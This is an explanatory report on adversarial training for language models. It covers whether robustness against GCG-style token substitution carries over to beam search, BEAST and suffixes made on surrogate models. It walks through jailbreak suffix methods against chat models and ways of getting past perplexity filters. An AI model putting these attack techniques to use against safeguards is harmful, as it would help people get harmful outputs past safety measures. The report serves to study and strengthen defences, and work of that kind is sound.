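# How far adversarial training against one token-substitution attack protects a language model from beam search and from examples made on another model

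## What does it mean to train a model against an attack?

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine learning model harder to fool. Engineers attack their own model, collect the altered inputs on which it fails, and train it further on those inputs with the correct answers attached. Researchers first developed the method largely on image classifiers and later applied it to language models, where the attacker alters text instead of pixels. Its weakness is that the model trains only on inputs found by one particular attack, while a real attacker can search for others in a different way. Published studies disagree on whether the protection extends to those other inputs.

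A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It has a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of tokens, and an attack on text consists of choosing which tokens to put where.

### A spam filter and a few added words

Spam filtering is a harmless example. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied filters trained on half a million Hotmail messages from before May 2004. Such a filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can therefore leave the advertisement unchanged and append words from ordinary correspondence until the total falls below the threshold. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam stood 1 point above the threshold.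 On that scale, adding a word with a weight of −0.01 moves the median message a hundredth of the way to the threshold, and adding a list of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

The padded message is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model makes a mistake while the correct answer stays the same. If the spammer replaced the advertisement with a genuine note to a colleague, the message would not be an adversarial example, because the filter would be right to deliver it.

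Language models can do the same job as the older filters, and attackers can pad their inputs too. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into spam classifiers and attacked them by appending short strings of tokens. In one example, the attack adds a string beginning "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" to a legitimate email about a failed schedule download. No person would change their mind about the email because of these tokens, which the attack selected for their effect on the model, not for their meaning.

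The usual measure of an attack is its success rate. Howe and colleagues calculate this as the share of messages the model classified correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. Suppose a filter catches 95 of 100 spam messages and an attack then gets 19 of those 95 past it. The attack success rate is 19/95, or 20%. The five messages the filter missed before the attack don't count, since they show a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. The measure is valid only if the added text has not changed the right answer. The design of two of their classification tasks guarantees this; for the others, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand. Successes are harder to count with a chat model, because someone or something must judge whether a reply is harmful. For chat models, they started from harmful requests that the model had refused and used a second language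 model as the judge.

### What the attacker may do

A success rate is hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what the attacker was allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds the computing effort that an attack takes. Together, these give a threat model for text four parts: the changes the attacker may make, what the attacker knows, the computing budget and the goal.

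The permitted changes are the ones that the rules for altering the input allow. A rule might let the spammer append up to ten tokens to the end of the message and change nothing else. The perturbation set of an input x, written S(x), contains every altered version of x that the rules allow. For images, the rule usually limits how much any pixel's value may change. For text, it has to specify how many tokens may change and where.

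An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box access, where they can inspect all of it, to black-box access, where they see at most its answers. Lowd and Meek compared spammers who never saw which messages the filter blocked with spammers who could send it test messages. A well-chosen list of up to 150 words got half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters without feedback, and 30 words were enough with it. Relying on attackers to stay ignorant is therefore risky, and Carlini and colleagues advise designing for an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed the same rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century.

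The budget limits the computing time or the number of test messages the attacker may use in the search. A spammer's goal is to get spam accepted as legitimate mail, and the spammer gains nothing from the opposite mistake. Someone attacking a chat model may want it to answer a request it would normally refuse.

Carlini and colleagues argue that without such a statement, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The statement also limits what counts as a refutation. If a defence is claimed to withstand ten appended tokens and someone breaks it with fifty, they have learned something useful about the system but have not refuted the claim. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

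An attack is narrower than a threat model because it is one particular procedure for searching the perturbation set, and many procedures can search the same set under the same rules. Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the procedure, as Lowd and Meek found with spam filters. They tried two ways of choosing words to add to a message, both without access to the filter. Random dictionary words made the message look more like spam, since much spam of the time already contained random words. Then they ranked words by how much more often they appeared in news reports and other public texts than in spam, and lists chosen this way worked well. Both methods were used against the same filter, under the same rule that the spammer could only add words, but an engineer who had tested the filter with dictionary words alone would have thought it safe.

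### The objective and why nobody can compute it

What one would like is a model that withstands everything in the perturbation set, however the attacker goes about the search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this wish the form that most later work uses. In the notation for text it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\ \right]$$

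Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is an input with its correct answer, drawn from the distribution 𝒟 of inputs that the model is meant to handle. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, for each input, the altered version x′ in S(x) that gives the highest loss. The 𝔼 averages these worst losses over all inputs. The outer minimum is the training problem of choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states essentially the same objective for classifiers built on language models.

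The formula does not specify an attack. If the loss is small even on the worst member of S(x), it is small on every other member, however the attacker finds it, whether with gradients, beam search or luck. Mądry and colleagues stress that a low value of the objective guarantees protection against every attack that the rules permit. A model that really met the objective could still fail on changes outside S(x).

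The trouble is the inner maximum. Take the rule that allows ten appended tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Each of the ten places can hold any of 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible strings is

$$50{,}000^{10} = 5^{10}\times 10^{40} \approx 9.8\times 10^{46}.$$

A machine that tested a billion strings a second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to test them all for one email. Adding an eleventh token would multiply that time by 50,000. Training would require this search for thousands of emails, and would require it again whenever the parameters changed.

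Random sampling does not solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests of that system would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

Pixel values vary smoothly, so an attack on an image model can search in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and moves that way while staying within the permitted limit. Mądry and colleagues trained their image models with an attack of this type, called projected gradient descent. An attack on text can still use gradients to help find promising swaps, but it has to replace whole tokens because a token can't be changed by a small amount.

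So in practice an attack stands in for the maximum. Write A(x, θ) for the altered input that the attack returns when someone runs it on input x against a model with parameters θ. Since A(x, θ) belongs to S(x),

$$L(\theta, A(x,\theta), y)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side of the inequality in the hope of lowering the right-hand side too, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that the right-hand side will fall. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but the model may still have one when the attack fails. Schwinn and colleagues describe attacks as giving a lower bound on the worst case and mathematical certificates as giving an upper bound, and they note that certificates are especially hard to obtain for models as large as today's language models. They also argued in 2025 that automatic attacks on language models were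 still weaker than skilled human attackers, which would make models look more robust than they are. If that is right, the gap between the two sides of the inequality can be wide, and training against a weak attack may leave much of it in place.

### The training loop

With an attack in place of the maximum, training becomes a loop. Howe and colleagues describe theirs in enough detail to follow. They begin with a model that has already learned the task from 20,000 ordinary examples, and then repeat these steps:

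1. Run the attack on a random selection of training inputs, against the model as it now stands.
2. Add the altered inputs, 200 per round, to a growing pool, each with its original correct answer.
3. Draw 1,000 training examples, partly from the pool and partly from the clean data.
4. Train the model on this mixture, save a copy, and go back to the first step.

The first step has to use the current model because training changes which inputs fool it. A string that fooled the filter in round one may fail in round five, when a different string works. The clean examples are included to keep the model accurate on ordinary mail while it learns to handle attacked mail. In the first round the mixture has 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. The number of attacked examples rises by 200 a round until it reaches 800 in the fourth, where it stays. From then on the pool is larger than the loop needs,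 and the sampling favours recent examples that still give a high loss.

Howe and colleagues also lengthened the search as training went on, from 8 steps to 64 for their gradient-guided attack. Otherwise, an attack of fixed strength would almost never succeed as the model became more robust, and the pool would fill with harmless strings. After training, they attacked the saved copies of the model using separate validation data and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

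This training takes a lot of computation, because every attacked example requires many runs of the full model. Some researchers avoid searching over tokens and instead disturb the model's hidden representations, which are the internal numbers it computes for each token. These numbers vary smoothly, so the small gradient steps used in attacks on images work here too. He and colleagues estimate that even then, an eight-step attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation. They reduce this by finding the disturbances on a slimmed-down copy of the model and applying them to the full one. These variants use the same training loop, but the disturbances no longer correspond to text that somebody could type, so the training relies on one more approximation to the objective.

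A hardened model is a model that has been through the loop. The term is incomplete without the name of the attack used in the first step, because that attack generated every altered input the model trained on.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

The literature uses the word "transfer" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The first concerns inputs. An attacker who cannot inspect the target may build an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then give the example unchanged to the target. Such an input is called a transferred example. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes this method and explains that it is feasible because inputs that fool one model often fool another that does the same task, even if the two differ in design or training data. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*,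 applied the method to spam. They found effective words using a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, without using the language models GPT-2 and BERT in the search. They then inserted the words into messages meant for spam filters built on those two models.

The other meaning of "transfer" is robustness transfer, where training a model against one attack also protects it against another. The image study *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) uses the word this way and examines how far robustness to one type of change extends to other types. The second attack may search the same perturbation set by a different method, or it may follow different rules, such as placing the added tokens at the start of the message instead of the end. Howe and colleagues test these two cases separately.

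A defender wants robustness to transfer but not adversarial examples, because transferred examples let an attacker succeed without access to the target. One experiment can involve both kinds of transfer. Suppose someone trains a spam filter to resist an attack on the filter itself, then sends it spam built to fool a different model. The spam messages are transferred examples, and whether the filter withstands them depends on whether its robustness transfers.

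This report considers a language model trained against a single token-substitution attack, which swaps tokens for others to raise the model's loss. Two other attacks could still succeed against such a model: beam search, which builds up the added text piece by piece while keeping several candidates, and examples made on another model, called a surrogate. Some studies find that most of the protection remains when the attack changes in this way, while others find that little does. The studies differ in models, tasks and threat models, so they may disagree partly because they measured different things.

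## How do token substitution, beam search and surrogate attacks find an input?

A threat model allows more altered texts than any attack can test, so each attack tests only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Attacks differ in how they select these texts, and this selection determines which inputs adversarial training can use.

### HotFlip: estimating a swap from the gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. In one example, changing one letter of "mood" moved a story about Soweto's centenary from the World category to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. An attacker could find such a change by trying every character at every position and running the classifier each time. With tokens this takes much more computation, since a 100-token message and a 50,000-token vocabulary allow about five million single swaps.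 HotFlip instead uses one forward pass through the model, which gives the loss, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient. It then uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every swap.

The estimate needs a way to write tokens as numbers. A one-hot vector is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the place of the token in question and 0 everywhere else. Let e_a be the vector for token a and e_b the vector for token b. Replacing a with b at position i changes the input by e_b − e_a, and the estimated change in the loss L is

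$$\Delta L\ \approx\ (e_b-e_a)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}L\ =\ \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,b}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

The attacker subtracts the gradient's entry for the old token from its entry for the new one. If the new token's entry is 1.7 and the old token's is 0.2, the estimated rise in loss is 1.5. HotFlip picks the swap with the largest estimate across all positions and tokens. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), a study of automatic essay scoring, writes the same product with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Both versions give the same result because turning a one-hot vector into an embedding is a linear operation.

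The estimate would be exact only if the loss changed linearly between the two tokens. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current input, so it predicts the effect of small steps well. Swapping a token is a large step, and the attack can't make it smaller because it has to land on another token in the vocabulary. The slope may flatten or reverse between the two tokens, so a swap with an estimated gain of 1.5 may raise the loss by only 0.3, or even lower it.

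Pairs of swaps add a further error. Let v_i and v_j be the changes at positions i and j, let g be the gradient, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as the input moves. Then

$$L(x+v_i+v_j)=L(x)+g_i^{\top}v_i+g_j^{\top}v_j+\tfrac12 v_i^{\top}H_{ii}v_i+\tfrac12 v_j^{\top}H_{jj}v_j+v_i^{\top}H_{ij}v_j+\dots$$

HotFlip's formula keeps only the two terms with g. It omits the last term written out, the interaction between the swaps, which can make a pair far more or less harmful than its members look separately. Ebrahimi and colleagues partly address this by recomputing the gradient after each flip, so that the estimate for the second flip reflects the first. With ten candidate sequences and a budget of 20 flips, the search needs only about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Testing every flip exactly at each stage, in a text of 200 characters with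 an alphabet of 70, would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

HotFlip requires white-box access, because nobody can compute the gradient without the model's parameters.

### GCG: checking the estimates before choosing

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, uses the same estimate but doesn't rely on it for the final choice. Zou, Wang and colleagues designed it for chat models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attacker appends a suffix of 20 tokens to the request, and the search alters only the suffix. The aim is to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, since a model that starts this way tends to go on to comply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening. GCG lowers the loss on an answer the attacker has chosen, whereas HotFlip raises the loss on the correct answer, so the signs are reversed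 but the method is the same.

Each step of the search goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every position in the suffix, and list the 256 tokens at each position with the most promising estimates.
2. Draw 512 single swaps at random from these lists.
3. Run the model on each of the 512 altered prompts and calculate the actual loss.
4. Adopt the swap with the lowest loss and start again from the new suffix.

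Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token suffix has a million possible single swaps at each step. The gradient narrows these to 5,120, and a random draw selects 512 of them for the exact test, or about one possible swap in 2,000. A swap that would work well is never tested if the gradient estimate for it is poor.

GCG closely resembles an older method, AutoPrompt, which first picks one position and then tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make models output specified harmful strings. The models, the rules and the number of exact tests per step were the same, so only the search procedure differed. On the open model Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

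Like HotFlip, GCG needs the model's parameters. It also works on classifiers if the attacker replaces the agreeable opening with the wrong label. Howe and colleagues used this version in the training loop described earlier, with a ten-token suffix and 128 exact tests per step.

### Beam search: keeping more than one candidate

GCG is a greedy search. At each step, it makes the best available change to a single suffix and drops the alternatives. Beam search keeps k candidates, where k is the beam width. In each round, it extends every candidate in the permitted ways, scores all the results and keeps the best k. With k = 1, it is greedy search. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) traces beam search back to speech recognition in the 1970s.

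Beam search doesn't determine how the attacker proposes or scores changes, so attacks that use it can differ a great deal. Ebrahimi and colleagues scored character flips with gradients. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) also uses gradients, but only to shortlist perhaps 20 tokens for each position. It then works through the positions from left to right and ranks the candidates by their actual loss. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) uses no gradients. It replaces words with synonyms and ranks the results by the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each class. An attacker can do this without access to the model's internals, provided the model returns those probabilities along with its answer.

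A wider beam finds better solutions but takes more computing time, according to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021). Zhu and colleagues measured this trade-off on film reviews, using a classifier built on the language model BERT. Greedy search fooled the classifier on 89.0% of reviews, with about 101 queries per review. A beam of width 10 fooled it on 92.6%, with about 516 queries per review.

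Comparisons between searches are often unfair because researchers introduce a new search and new rules for altering the text at the same time. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) tested several searches under identical rules. Against BERT classifiers on two sets of reviews, widening the beam from 1 to 8 raised the success rate by 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the reviews and the source of synonyms. Changing the source of synonyms had a much larger effect. On Yelp reviews, greedy search succeeded 39.5% of the time with one source and 93.2% with another.

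These gains are small, but they all come from models without adversarial training, where greedy search already finds many errors. Training against greedy search removes some of the errors it can find, and beam search may have a larger advantage in finding those that remain. The gain also depends on the task. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* reports little or no gain from beam search on classifiers but a substantial one on systems that answer questions about a passage.

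### A pair of swaps that greedy search misses

A small example shows how a greedy search can miss an error. The margin is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer, so the model makes a mistake when the margin falls below 0. The attacker may change two positions, using swap p or q at position 1 and swap r at position 2.

| Position 1 | Position 2 | Margin |
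|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 1.0 |
| p | unchanged | 0.4 |
| q | unchanged | 0.6 |
| unchanged | r | 0.8 |
| p | r | 0.3 |
| q | r | −0.2 |

Yoo and colleagues let all their searches edit each position at most once. Under that rule, a greedy search tests the three single swaps and keeps p, which gives the lowest margin. Only position 2 is left to edit, and adding r brings the margin to 0.3, so the search ends without fooling the model. A beam search of width 2 keeps both p and q after the first round. Adding r to each gives margins of 0.3 and −0.2, so the combination of q and r fools the model. The greedy search runs the model on four altered inputs and the beam search on five.

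Greedy search fails here because q and r strengthen each other. Alone, r lowers the margin by 0.2, but with q already in place it lowers it by 0.8. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies the opposite case, called submodularity, in which each swap adds less the more swaps are already in place. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that some common text classifiers have this property, and that greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible effect. Even with that guarantee, greedy search can miss a weakness. If the best attack lowers a margin of 1.0 by 1.2, greedy search might lower it by only 0.76, and the model would still answer correctly.

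Suppose an engineer now uses the greedy search for adversarial training. If the training loop accepts only inputs that fool the model, this text contributes nothing, because the search failed. If the loop accepts every altered input, as Howe and colleagues' does, the model trains on p with r. Neither loop trains the model on q with r, the only combination that fools it. The search will keep missing that pair in later rounds as long as p alone gives a lower margin than q alone. Training on p might eventually raise p's margin above 0.6, and the search would then start with q and find the pair. Until then, the search always fails, and the engineer may conclude that the model is robust.

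GCG would escape this trap because it can edit a position again. From p with r, swapping p for q takes the margin to −0.2. However, GCG tests one swap at a time, so it may miss combinations that become harmful only when several tokens change together. Beam search can also miss a successful combination. If position 1 has another swap, s, with a margin of 0.5, a beam of width 2 keeps p and s and discards q. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* identifies this as the method's main defect, since a poor set of early candidates spoils every later round.

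Ebrahimi and colleagues met a similar gap between training and testing. To save time during training, they computed the gradient once and made all the flips it ranked highest together, ignoring interactions between them. They then tested the adversarially trained model with beam search, which they describe as "strictly stronger" than the training attack. Beam search succeeded on 98.16% of inputs against the original model and 69.32% against the trained one. Training on random character changes lowered its success rate only to 95.63%. Training on the faster gradient attack therefore gave some protection against beam search, though far from enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining weakness to the stronger search, but they do not report how often the training attack still worked on the trained model, so some of the 69.32% may be errors that training on the faster attack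 had not yet removed.

### BEAST: building the text from likely tokens

The searches so far edit text that is already there. BEAST, short for Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack, writes its suffix from left to right, as a language model writes a sentence. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, describe the procedure for chat models:

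1. Give the model the request and draw k different tokens from its predictions of what comes next. These are the first k candidates.
2. For each candidate, draw k possible next tokens in the same way, which makes k × k longer candidates.
3. Score each one by how probable it makes the reply that the attacker wants.
4. Keep the best k and repeat from step 2 until the suffix reaches its full length.

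The search returns the best-scoring suffix it has found. Sadasivan and colleagues used suffixes of 40 tokens. With k = 15, the attack scores 225 candidates per round, and it reached a 98% success rate against Vicuna-7B in 2.65 minutes per request. With k = 3, it scores nine per round and reached 66% in ten seconds. These figures depend on a lenient test, which counts an attack as successful if any of five replies contains no stock refusal phrase. Human raters who read a sample of replies came to a similar figure, 96%. Llama-2-7B-Chat was much harder to attack: the success rate was 12% in two minutes.

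Sampling keeps the text probable because a token's chance of entering the search depends on how well it fits what comes before. If the model gives a token a probability of one in a million at every point, a full run with k = 15, which makes about 8,800 draws, has a less than 1% chance of drawing it even once. GCG could select the same token at its first step if the gradient favoured it. BEAST can in principle reach any string, but it almost never tests one that contains very improbable tokens, and many of GCG's suffixes contain such tokens. BEAST also cannot change a token it has already placed, so it loses any suffix that scores badly at an early stage.

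The restriction helps an attacker get past a perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text. Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds each token on average, and it is high for gibberish. Sadasivan and colleagues set a filter to reject any prompt with a higher perplexity than every ordinary request in their dataset. With this filter, BEAST's success rate in one minute fell from 89% to 70%, so most of its suffixes passed. A larger k weakens this advantage because the search then draws less likely tokens more often.

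BEAST uses no gradients, and Howe and colleagues classify it as a black-box attack, but the attacker needs more than the model's answers. The attacker needs the probabilities of possible next tokens to draw candidates, and the probability of the desired reply to score them. A classifier doesn't predict next tokens, so Howe and colleagues drew them from a separate small language model and used the classifier only for scoring. They also used weaker attack settings than Sadasivan and colleagues did.

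### Searching on another model

An attacker who can't get gradients or probabilities from the target can run any of these searches on a surrogate model and send the resulting string to the target.

| Attack | What the attacker needs from the model being searched | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Parameters, for the gradient | One, or k with a beam |
| GCG | Parameters, for the gradient and the exact loss | One |
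| Beam search over synonyms (Zhu and colleagues) | Class probabilities for any text | k |
| BEAST | Next-token probabilities and the probability of the desired reply | k |
| Any of these on a surrogate | The same access to the surrogate; only the ability to send text to the target | As in the chosen search |

Zou and colleagues used this procedure to attack commercial chat models, whose parameters they could not see. They optimised one suffix for 25 harmful requests and against two or four open models at once, so that it wouldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. At each step they summed the models' gradients to make the shortlist and summed their losses to choose the swap. The gradients can be added only if the models divide text into the same tokens, because each gradient has one entry per token in the vocabulary. The target can have a different vocabulary, since it receives the suffix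 as text and splits it into its own tokens. Some of the suffixes worked on models that used quite different tokens, though the success rate varied widely between targets.

A longer search on the surrogate can produce an example that transfers less well. In one run, Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix against four open models and tested it on other models along the way. At first, the loss on the open models fell steeply and the suffix worked increasingly well on the others. Halfway through the run, the loss levelled off and the suffix began to work less well on the other models. They interpret this as possible overfitting, in which the search adapts the suffix to peculiarities that the target does not share.

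Those differences between models can also help the attacker. In the example with swaps p, q and r, a surrogate might have a margin of 0.5 after p, 0.3 after q, and −0.4 after q and r together. A greedy search on the surrogate starts with q, adds r and succeeds. When the attacker sends the result to the target, the target also makes a mistake, because its margin for the same pair is −0.2. The same greedy algorithm that failed when run directly on the target has now found the input that was missing from the target's training.

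## Why might protection against one search fail against another?

Greedy search missed a pair of swaps that beam search found under the same rules. Such pairs may be rare, or they may account for most of the risk to an adversarially trained model. Which is true depends on how many of the adversarial examples in the perturbation set an attack misses.

### What a failed attack proves

Fix a perturbation set S, and let F be the share of inputs for which at least one altered version in S fools the model. For any attack A that stays inside S,

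$$\text{success rate}(A)\ \le\ F$$

because every success of A is an input that already counts towards F. If F is 2%, then GCG, beam search and strings built on a surrogate can each succeed on at most 2% of inputs. It makes no difference who ran the search or on which model, since the text that reaches the target is simply one member of S.

An attack's success rate gives only a lower bound on F. If GCG succeeds on 2% of inputs, F could be 2% or 90%. Running another attack can raise the bound. Suppose GCG breaks 5 of 100 emails and beam search breaks 12, including 3 that GCG also breaks. Together the attacks break 14, so F is at least 14%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

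The same reasoning in terms of loss says when protection must carry over. For each input, let g be the gap between the highest loss in S and the loss that the training attack A reaches. Then for any other attack B inside S,

$$L(B)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in S(x)} L\ =\ L(A)+g.$$

Adversarial training lowers L(A), the loss that search A can cause. If the gap g between L(A) and the loss that search B can cause stays small, B must become weaker too. But if g grows as L(A) falls, B may remain as effective as before even though the training score improves.

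### How much a search can miss

Researchers usually can't measure g, because they would need to know the worst input. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, avoided this problem by building test cases with known solutions. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but a few unusual contexts make it produce something else, such as a closing bracket. The researchers put many token sequences in front of prefixes like "Barack", using up to a million random ones where there were too many to list, and recorded what the model produced. They then set the rarest continuation as the target and tested whether two published attacks could find any sequence of the same length that produced it.

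The attack ARCA, which reportedly generalises and outperforms HotFlip, solved 11.1% of the cases, and another attack, GBDA, solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The targets were deliberately hard, with a prevalence of about one in a million, and the tests didn't include GCG, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often GCG misses an ordinary error. But GPT-2 had no adversarial training, so the misses came from the searches, not from a defence.

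Without such tests, a model can seem robust only because the search used against it was weak. ARCA made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of trials. Later in 2023, GCG made it produce 88% of the target harmful strings. The rules and targets differed, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but it would have been a serious mistake to treat the 8% as a measure of Vicuna's safety.

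### When a transferred example does better than full access

A defender who has no known errors to test a white-box search against can use examples made on another model, called a surrogate. An attacker with white-box access to the target can also make such examples, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often as transferred ones. If a white-box attack fails on an email, but a string made on a surrogate under the same rules fools the target on that email, then the white-box search missed a string it could have chosen.

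Athalye and colleagues found this pattern in an image defence called thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The conversion jumps in steps and has no useful gradient, so the defence's designers wrote a special white-box attack for it and trained the model against that attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trained model was 80% accurate under the designers' attack but 67% accurate under examples transferred from another adversarially trained model. The designers' attack had therefore missed errors on at least 13 of every 100 images. Accuracy fell to 30% when Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the steps to compute the gradient, which means the transferred examples had revealed only about a quarter of the errors that the designers' attack missed.

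Adversarial examples made on another model are normally weaker than those made on the target model itself. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 model with projected gradient descent, and it was 50.0% accurate under a seven-step white-box attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples made with the same attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the copy had no adversarial training.

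The two attacks should be compared on each input, because transferred examples can succeed less often overall and still break inputs that the white-box attack could not. If the transferred examples fail, this does not show that the white-box attack was thorough, because the surrogate may have been a poor one.

Athalye and colleagues list further warning signs, including random sampling that finds errors where a gradient attack finds none, and a success rate that doesn't rise when the attacker is allowed to change the input more. The second sign is less reliable for text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) explains that extra tokens enlarge the search space, so an attack with a fixed amount of computation covers a smaller part of it. A longer suffix may therefore fail more often even if the gradients are good.

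### Missed errors, changed rules and larger budgets

A new attack may break a hardened model because the search used in training missed inputs in S that the model gets wrong, because the new attack uses inputs outside S, or because it uses more computation. These cases need different remedies, and the success rate alone doesn't show which one occurred.

The easiest explanation to check, at least in principle, is that the second attack left S, because each successful string can be compared with the rules for what S allows. Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers against attack tokens at the end of a message, then moved the tokens elsewhere. When the tokens were 90% of the way through the message, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens were at the start, no model was reliably protected. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that GCG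 had searched the original set badly.

Some departures from S are easy to miss. Howe and colleagues gave GCG ten tokens and BEAST 25, so BEAST's success against their GCG-trained models could come from the extra length as easily as from the different search. A suffix made on a surrogate may also exceed a ten-token limit unintentionally, because ten tokens on the surrogate may become 14 when the target tokenizes the same text.

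To check whether a difference in computation explains the result, a tester can give both attacks the same number of runs of the model and then let the training attack continue for much longer. If GCG with ten times as many steps breaks the emails that beam search broke, it only needed more steps to find those errors. If GCG's success rate levels off and beam search still breaks emails that GCG does not, the method of search is the likelier cause. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with computation even against adversarially trained models. In their spam experiments, when the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker needed more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than double.

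Researchers disagree about whether an attack that uses more computation refutes a defence. Jain and colleagues want the threat model to include a computational budget. They set theirs at the 513,000 model evaluations that GCG used across two models, and they note that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. A defence that multiplies this computation is worth having. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on computing power. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Each position makes sense for a different kind of claim. An error that only a larger search finds still counts towards F, so it refutes a claim of robustness over all of S, but not a claim explicitly limited to attacks that use up to 513,000 evaluations.

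Jain and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that an attacker facing an adversarially trained image model would switch to another type of alteration, whereas one facing a language model might need only a different optimiser. If they are right, adversarial training on text can fail even when the attack's rules stay the same, and the reason must lie in the gap g.

### How training can hide errors from the attack

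Gradient masking can widen the gap, because the model's errors remain but its gradients no longer lead an attack to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences from a 2018 conference, all claiming white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely, including thermometer encoding, and one partly, under the threat models their designers had chosen.

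Those seven defences masked the gradient by design, but training can also do it unintentionally. Adversarial training favours any change in the parameters that makes the attack return harmless inputs. The change may remove the model's errors, or it may alter the gradient so that it leads the attack away from errors that remain. The survey's two defences without masking both used adversarial training, so the method risks masking the gradient but doesn't always do so.

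On text, a misleading gradient would hurt some attacks more than others. HotFlip chooses swaps directly from the gradient, so it would fail. GCG would still measure the true loss of 512 swaps at each step, but the shortlist it draws them from would be no better than chance, so it would become a random search that keeps its best result. BEAST uses no gradients, so it would be unaffected.

A surrogate can also get round a masked gradient. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with two networks that compute the same function by different internal routes. One turns an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and combines them with weights w. The other uses transformed numbers and correspondingly transformed weights, for some invertible matrix Q:

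$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\varphi(x))\ =\ w\cdot\varphi(x)$$

The two outputs agree for every input x, so an altered input harms both equally. Adding a disturbance δ to the internal activations changes one output by w·δ and the other by w·(Qδ), which generally differ. In the corresponding experiments, sequences of 80 optimised vectors, fed to a language model in place of tokens, broke the models they were made for but mostly failed on others.

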